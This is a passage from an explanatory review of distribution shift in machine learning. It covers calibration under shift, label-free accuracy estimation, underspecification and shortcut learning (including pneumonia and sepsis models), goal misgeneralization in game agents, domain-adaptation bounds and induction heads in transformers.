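| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

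Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged photographs and under small shifts, but much less well under large ones. It was worse than no correction on the advertising data. This fits the view that calibration assumes new data resemble old data, since the temperature is fitted only to the old data.

Ensembles did best on images, probably because networks that agree on ordinary pictures disagree on strange ones. If five networks each have 95% confidence in one of two labels but split three to two, their average confidence is 59%. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A larger single network brought no such benefit under medium or strong shifts. On the advertising data, ensembles did not improve the ECE, but they still ranked cases better at most levels of shift.

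### Language models in other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the gap changes when a model answers the same questions in another language instead of English. It tested 25 open language models that other software uses to make decisions, such as which tool to call or whether a request is harmful. The table shows changes from English in percentage points. The last column uses the confidence threshold above which 95% of a model's English answers were right, applied unchanged to the other language.

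| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence gap | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. The average gap between them was 0.4 points in English, so most of the overconfidence was absent in English. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%, even though fewer answers passed the threshold. The change in the gap varied widely between tasks. On reasoning questions, confidence and accuracy fell equally, but on safety questions in Swahili the gap grew by 11.6 points.

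The true effect is probably larger, because about a fifth of the non-English questions in the main results were translated by a language model. Models were more accurate on such translations than on human translations of the same questions in all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues.

Fitting a separate temperature for each new language, using 500 labelled questions in that language, reduced the ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

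Training may cause part of the problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning on widely used languages can make a model much more confident in languages with little training data, while improving its accuracy in them only slightly or not at all.

### Later dates and unfamiliar questions

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' forecasts of events before and after their knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. It told the models to ignore what they knew about the earlier events. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 before the cutoff and 0.24 after it. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243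 on the same two sets of questions, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The models' scores jumped in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, matching their cutoffs.

These figures show that a model's results on questions whose answers it may remember are a poor guide to how well it forecasts later events. Because the Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, we can't tell from them how far confidence lagged behind the drop in accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, so comparisons of this kind also need a margin around the cutoff.

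*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in accuracy at the cutoff. The study asked models yes-or-no questions about whether specific scientific advances would happen. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% of questions correctly after its cutoff, 1.2 points less than before it, and the models were substantially overconfident. A likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that models learn widely reported events but not the results of individual papers. If so, the cutoff marks a shift only for facts that a model would have learned had they come before it.

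The largest gaps between expected and actual accuracy come from very hard questions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average answer was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%), a gap of 51 points. The probabilities still helped rank the conjectures. The model resolved 2 of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%, and 3 of the 8 it rated between 80% and 89%. Without a matched set of familiar conjectures, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

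Errors in the answer key can also inflate the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of expert-level questions for which models also state their confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models' calibration errors on it were above 70%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later corrected faulty questions and answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the revised questions rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Its calibration error on the full set fell from 56% to 49%.

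Better training can help a model's calibration carry over to new kinds of data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, which also improved calibration on general science and trivia questions, though not completely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a calibration method on some languages and tested it on others, where its ECE was 8 points, compared with 14 for the models' own word probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee does not apply when the calibration and test data come from different distributions.

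### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring the confidence gap requires labels for the new data, which a hospital installing an X-ray classifier may not have. Several methods therefore try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, but this is correct only if the model is still calibrated on the new data.

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the difference of confidences, which treats a fall in confidence as an equal fall in accuracy. For the model with 88% accuracy whose confidence fell from 92% to 88%, this method predicts an accuracy of 84%. The true figure was 72%, so the estimate is 12 points too high. The error always equals the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy, because the method treats that gap as constant. In Tamil, it would have overestimated the accuracy of the models that Du and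 colleagues tested by 2.7 points on average.

Guillory and colleagues also used artificially damaged images to fit a line relating changes in confidence to changes in accuracy. On natural shifts, such as drawings in place of photographs, using this line reduced the error of the accuracy estimates by nearly half compared with the other methods they tried. Common statistical distances between the old and new images did not predict accuracy reliably.

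*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which predicts accuracy by counting the cases with confidence scores above a threshold instead of averaging the scores. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation cases from the old distribution. ATC sets the threshold so that 100 of these cases, the number the model got wrong, score below it. If 250 of 1,000 new cases score below the same threshold, ATC predicts 75% accuracy.

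The model can be right on cases below the threshold and wrong on cases above it. At the old site, these two groups are equal in size, so they cancel out, and ATC assumes that they still do on the new data. If the true accuracy there is 60%, the model makes 400 errors, and at least 150 of them are above the threshold. ATC has then predicted only 15 points of the 30-point fall in accuracy.

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the fraction of new examples on which they disagree as an estimate of their error rate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) refines this idea for cases where networks' accuracies on the old and new data are closely correlated. It compares how often many pairs of networks agree on the old data and on the new data. Agreement is misleading when both networks rely on the same shortcut, because they then make the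 same errors.

Garg and colleagues compared several methods for estimating accuracy on image and text classifiers that had been temperature-scaled on the old data. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
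| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error nearly tripled when familiar categories contained kinds of living things absent from training. Most of these shifts leave the meaning of the labels unchanged (a blurred photograph of a cat is still labeled "cat"), so the results provide little evidence about concept shift.

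### Why every estimate needs an assumption about the shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Their argument has four steps:

1. The estimator has, at most, complete knowledge of the old distribution p(x, y), the distribution of new inputs p(x), and the classifier.
2. Accuracy on the new data also depends on p(y|x) there, meaning how likely each label is for a given new input. Without an assumption about the shift, more than one version of p(y|x) is compatible with everything the estimator has.
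3. If two versions differ on inputs that actually occur, some classifier has different accuracies under them. With two labels, such a classifier always chooses the label that is less likely under version A than under version B. It is then less accurate under A on every input where the versions differ, so the differences can't cancel.
4. The estimator receives the same information in both cases and gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one.

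Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier therefore requires an assumption that leaves only one possible p(y|x). Knowing p(y|x) is also enough to find the best prediction for each input, so this general estimation problem is as hard as finding the best classifier.

The proof in step 3 uses a classifier built to make the two versions differ. The differences might cancel for some other classifiers, but the problem also affects sensible ones. Suppose half the patients at the old hospital have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on 90% of their X-rays and on 30% of the other patients' X-rays. A classifier that reports pneumonia whenever it detects a shadow is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 36% of X-rays show a shadow, compared with 60% at the old one.

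Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a shadow is the same as before, and the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital is 83%. Under label shift, pneumonia has become rarer, with a prevalence of 10%, and accuracy is 72%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases. If the classifier was calibrated at the old hospital, its average confidence rises from 80% to 83%, which matches its accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under label shift. Using a calibrated model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data therefore amounts to assuming covariate shift.

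The proof doesn't show how often real shifts break a method's assumption, and ATC's small errors on several benchmarks suggest that its assumption often holds approximately. But a fixed classifier's outputs depend only on its inputs. If every label were reversed while the inputs stayed the same, accuracy could fall from 90% to 10% without changing confidence, the share of scores below a threshold or the agreement between networks. A measure based only on outputs can therefore estimate how accurate a model expects to be, but checking whether the model is that accurate requires labels or outside knowledge about the shift.

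A modest number of labels is enough to detect a large error in an accuracy estimate. With 200 randomly chosen and labeled new cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the model were right on 120 of them, its accuracy would lie between about 50% and 70%, which would rule out ATC's estimate of 75%.

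## Why the assumption fails under distribution shift

A model can score well on held-out data and badly after a shift even if nobody made a mistake in training or testing it. The usual explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. Several rules fit the training data equally well.
2. The learner's inductive bias, not the data, determines which of these rules the model follows.
3. Held-out data from the same source cannot tell the rules apart.
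4. A distribution shift can separate them.

If all four premises are true, a good test score does not show that a model has learned the rule its developers wanted. The model may still have learned that rule, and some shifts may not hurt it. How often real models fail under shift depends on how well each premise holds for them.

### Many rules fit the same data

The "grue" example is enough to establish the first premise, but it uses a contrived rule that learners may never follow. The premise matters only if ordinary training can produce models that follow different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

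D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population would be ill at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. When they fitted the model to early counts, the epidemic it predicted depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting.

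### What determines which rule a model follows

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, trained networks on pictures that each joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a plane, so either half was enough to find the label. They then paired digits and photographs at random and fitted a new final layer to see whether the networks' activations still distinguished cars from planes. This layer was right 51.5% of the time for a network trained on labels, barely better than guessing, and 86.1% of the time for networks trained without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. Both kinds of network were trained on the same pictures, so the training method determined which information they kept.

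However, a network can keep a cue without using it. When the researchers fitted the final layer on the original pairs, its accuracy on the photographs was close to 50% for every type of network, including those whose activations distinguished cars from planes well. The final layer relied on the digit, which is much easier to recognise.

Preferences of this kind also appear in reinforcement learning, which trains a program called an agent by rewarding its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

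Chance, as well as inductive bias, affects whether a model fails under distribution shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out sentences, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but don't imply each other. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that scores 0% is following a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first.

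*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these copies. Those that did relatively well on reordered words and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. So small random differences led the copies to distinct solutions rather than variants of the same one. Inductive bias narrows the range of rules a network is likely to learn, but which of those rules it learns can still depend on chance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a stronger inductive bias might reduce the variation.

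The copies performed reasonably consistently on five of the six main groups of test sentences, and even the best copy was far from reliable on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. The experiment therefore shows that chance affects how strongly a network relies on a shortcut, but no copy learned the grammar properly.

### Why held-out data cannot tell the rules apart

The grue-like rule for the pneumonia detector agrees with the intended rule on every X-ray from Mount Sinai, so no test on those X-rays can tell them apart. Rules that disagree on only a few cases are almost as hard to distinguish. Suppose two models disagree on 1 in 1,000 cases. A test set of 10,000 cases would contain about ten such cases, so the models' scores would differ by about 0.1 percentage points at most, which is well within the 1.4-point margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

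D'Amour and colleagues tested the premise with 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

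| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Networks that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs differed much more on some of the damaged ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs did not help predict their scores on the damaged ones, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

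Part of any spread in test error between networks is luck, because a finite test set suits some networks better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between 1,000 copies of BERT-base trained to recognise paraphrases. Their test error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that the standard deviation of their error rates on the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. The 15% of copies with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing a copy by its validation score improves test performance very little.

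Luck is a weaker explanation for the differences after a shift. Even with only 100 test sentences, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, far too small to explain a range of 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread in the ResNet-50s' accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell randomly among the networks. The actual spread was clearly larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.203).

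The same problem affects medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting values. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but differed clearly on a fifth. A hospital with only the four familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either network.

### When held-out data favour the shortcut

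A model that uses a shortcut can also score higher on held-out data than one that uses the right rule. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, because the shortcut does improve predictions on the training distribution. A developer who chooses the model with the best test score will therefore tend to choose one that uses the shortcut.

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined AUC is higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is usually enough to tell which of two X-rays shows pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray is enough to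 get an AUC of 0.861.

At the hospital system in Indiana, which had supplied no training data, the detector's AUC was 0.815. This is far below 0.931, but no lower than the AUCs within Mount Sinai and the NIH. So the fall shows that 0.931 was an overestimate of how well the network reads X-rays anywhere, not that the network is worse at reading those from Indiana.

To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new patients from those hospitals but not on patients in Indiana.

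A model can perform worse at a new hospital because the cases there are harder, even if it uses no shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays had an AUC 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai. But a network trained at the NIH reached only 0.750 on the same NIH patients, 0.033 more than the Mount Sinai network, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the networks is clearer on Mount Sinai's patients, where the NIH network had an AUC of 0.695 and the Mount Sinai network 0.802.

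### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. Getting the coin and running to the right end earn the same reward on all such levels, so testing an agent on new ones cannot show which of the two it has learned to do.

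The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills after the shift but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent could have learned either to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. This result alone doesn't show which, but their further experiments supported moving right.

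A summary score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because agents often run into the coin by accident on their way to the end. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

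### A sepsis alarm that did worse than expected

The consequences are more serious when hospitals rely on such scores. In 2018 the records-software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other company data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

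Part of this gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The two evaluations therefore used different labels, as the hospitals in the pneumonia study did. A model can predict billing codes well but still be poor at predicting which patients are becoming ill.

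The model may also have relied on a shortcut. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for its poor results. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it predicts a sepsis diagnosis well but is little use for warning the doctor.

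The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But each health system had first adjusted the new model using its own past records. This reduces the distribution shift, so the improvement does not show that a single model works everywhere. Epic had also replaced a regression with an ensemble of decision trees and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from local data.

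Even after this adjustment, the same score meant different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### A limit on the error after a shift

The argument so far shows that error can rise after a shift, but not by how much. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for problems with two labels. For every rule h that the learner can choose,

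new error of h ≤ old error of h + divergence + joint error.

A rule's error is the share of cases it gets wrong. The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the learner can choose, between how often the two rules disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. The joint error is the error of h\* on the old data plus its error on the new data, where h\* is the rule that makes this sum smallest.

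The proof has three steps:

1. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h\* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement on the new data exceeds the rate on the old data by at most the divergence.
3. On the old data, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors.

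Adding these together gives the bound.

The bound is informative when the learner has few rules to choose from and the shift is small. Suppose a blood test gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, patients with scores above 60 have a disease, and each available rule is a cut-off. A model with a cut-off of 58 is wrong on 2% of cases. At a new clinic, the share of scores above 50 rises from 50% to 55%, with scores still spread evenly within each half. Two cut-offs disagree only on the scores between them, so the divergence is the largest change in the probability of any interval, which is 5 percentage points. A cut-off of 60 is right at both clinics, so the joint error is zero. By the bound, the model's error at the new clinic is at most 2% + 5% + 0% = 7%. Its actual error there is 2.2%.

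The bound is useless for the pneumonia detector. A large network can learn a rule that identifies Mount Sinai's X-rays and another that always answers no. Judging by the hospital classifier that Zech and colleagues trained, these two rules would disagree on 99.98% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and on at most 0.06% of the NIH's. The divergence is therefore at least 99.9%, so the bound doesn't rule out errors on practically every NIH X-ray, however accurate the detector was at Mount Sinai. Some of this divergence comes from irrelevant details such as the metal token, but they still increase the bound.

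The joint error matters most when the meaning of the labels changes. Suppose the new clinic's scores are spread exactly as at the old one, so the divergence is zero, but its doctors diagnose the disease only above 80. For any cut-off between 60 and 80, the errors at the two clinics add up to 20%. No other cut-off has a lower total, so the joint error is 20%. The bound for the model with a cut-off of 58 is 22%, which is also its true error at the new clinic.

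We can estimate the divergence with enough unlabelled cases from both places, because it depends only on how often rules disagree, and checking that requires no labels. The joint error, however, depends on which answers are right at the new clinic. In the last example, the unlabelled scores look exactly as they would if the doctors had kept the old definition, so we couldn't detect the joint error of 20% however many scores we collected. Garg and colleagues use the same limitation, that unlabelled cases alone can't show which answers are right, to prove that estimating accuracy without labels requires an assumption about the shift.

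Reducing the divergence can even do harm. Some training methods try to make a network's activations look the same in both places. A network that gave every X-ray identical activations would have a divergence of zero, but it would have to give them all the same answer. The better of the two possible answers, "no pneumonia", is wrong on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the joint error would be 35.4%. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) warn in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* that forcing activations to be independent of where the data came from can increase both concept shift in the activations and test error.

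Federici and colleagues also prove a lower limit on error, which shows that sometimes no rule works in both places. They measure a model's error in bits, by how far its probabilities are from the true ones. If half the data come from each place, the model's errors in the two places add up to at least twice the information that the place gives about the label once the input is known. For example, if an X-ray has a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 2.3% chance at the NIH, knowing the hospital gives 0.25 bits of information about the label. The errors on X-rays like it then add up to at least 0.5 bits for any model that doesn't know the hospital. No rule that uses only the X-ray could give both probabilities correctly, so this failure is different from choosing the wrong rule.

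### Accuracy before and after a shift often rises together

Test scores often predict performance after a shift very well, which suggests that they depend partly on which rule a model has learned. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many models before and after shifts in photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The two accuracies usually lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other on suitably transformed scales, even for models that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training.

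This is a good reason to prefer a model with 90% accuracy to one with 80%, but it doesn't make either figure a reliable forecast of accuracy after a shift. Accuracy can fall a long way while the models keep the same ranking. For example, a line could predict 60% for the weaker model and 72% for the stronger one.

The line also gives little information about models with nearly the same test score, which are the ones the argument concerns. The 50 ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained would sit at almost the same place on its horizontal axis. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs, which is too small to explain the standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was somewhat more closely related to accuracy on ObjectNet, with rank correlations of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, but only the BiT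 correlation was clearly above zero.

Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker relationships for some kinds of image damage and for slides of tumour tissue from different hospitals. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the ranking of models could change completely. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify faces as male or female using pictures in which hair colour indicated gender, then reversed this pattern in the test pictures. Average accuracy fell from 99.13% to 28.34%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the networks must have been relying on hair colour. VGG-11 had the lowest accuracy of the six networks before the shift and the second highest after it. But all six had scored between 98.7% and 99.8% before the shift, so this change in ranking is weak evidence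 against a general linear relationship.

The kind of shift affected accuracy more than the choice of network did. When hair colour had not predicted gender in training, average accuracy fell only from 97.85% to 87.81% on test pictures with hair colours missing from the training data.

Later work found exceptions outside such artificial examples. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) showed that models with higher accuracy before a shift can have lower accuracy after it. It argues that earlier studies could miss this by comparing too narrow a selection of models. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. If this is right, a straight-line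 relationship between accuracy before and after a shift is partly a sign that the benchmark cannot expose shortcuts.

### Broad training data rule out some of the wrong rules

Broader training data weaken the argument's first premise, because each new kind of variation can eliminate rules that fit the narrower data. A little variation can be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the coin game's training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

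However, the variation has to be in the relevant feature. *CoinRun* describes an agent that trained on 100,000 different levels and still did little better than the baseline, because the coin was in the same place in every level. Small changes in that feature are not always enough. In another maze game, where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until this region was quite large.

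BiT's results show both the benefit and the limits of training image models on broad data. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was twice that of ResNet-50, and pairs of BiT networks disagreed on 25% of the pictures, compared with 51% for pairs of ResNet-50s. But on pictures with altered contrast, accuracy varied more among BiT networks than among ResNet-50s, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 0.8 points. BiT was also larger than ResNet-50, so its extra training images may not explain all of the improvement on ObjectNet.

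Current language models were trained on far more varied text than the BERT copies, and people often use them without further training on a single narrow dataset. The range of 0% to 66% therefore doesn't predict how they would handle the same sentences. Shifts still affect them, though usually less. The open models that Du and colleagues tested lost only a few points of accuracy on average outside English.

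## Attention heads that continue earlier patterns

Researchers often can't tell from test scores which of several rules a model follows, so some look for the rule in the model's components. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text (tokens are words or pieces of words), an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again, which is a simple form of the uniformity assumption.

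### Two heads in sequence

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, illustrates how they work together with the sequence A B C A B, whose pattern continues with C:

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies a record of it. The position of C now contains the information that B came before it.
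2. At the last position, the induction head compares the current token, B, with these records. It finds a match at C, gives that position most of its attention and copies C into its output, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

An induction head can't do this alone. A head calculates attention from the contents of the two positions involved, and the position of C contains no information about B until a head in an earlier layer copies it there. Ordinary transformers with only one layer therefore have no induction heads.

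The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that induction heads can therefore work on out-of-distribution text, as long as the statistics early in the text are representative of those later on.

Suppose the current token has appeared three times before, followed twice by C and once by D. A head that attends equally to all three matches gives C two thirds of its attention, which is C's observed frequency, as in Carnap's rule with λ = 0. The rest of the network supplies something like a starting guess. A head that favoured recent matches would discount older evidence, much like the decay factors fitted to language models.

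In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that whether a network develops induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in its training text and how reliable these repetitions are. So the heads form when predicting that earlier pairs will recur works well on that text.

### Prefix-matching and copying scores

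Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads with two scores, both measured on random tokens. Nothing learned from ordinary text helps predict such tokens, so a model can predict a repeated random sequence only by using the repetition.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives, from each token, to the tokens that came right after its earlier occurrences. The test input is a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses a simpler version with 50 random tokens repeated once. In that version, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the correct position for 40 of the repeated tokens, and none for the other ten, scores 0.72.

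The copying score measures whether a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. It ranges from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' probabilities, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's probability.

Some researchers identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice by citing earlier evidence that nearly all heads contribute to copying, so a copying score does not distinguish induction heads well. But in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. Prefix matching alone would class these as induction heads, even though they lower the probability of the token that came next earlier in the text.

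### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, during the same period that induction heads formed. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

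The evidence for small models is causal. Removing induction heads from attention-only models eliminated almost all of the advantage. A change to the architecture automatically gave each position information about the token before it, so models no longer needed a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

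They did no ablations on the large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and the evidence there was mainly that the two changes happened together. They acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause. For example, the network might learn to combine heads across layers, which might produce other useful mechanisms at the same time. The shared timing is also less striking than in the small models, because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model during training.

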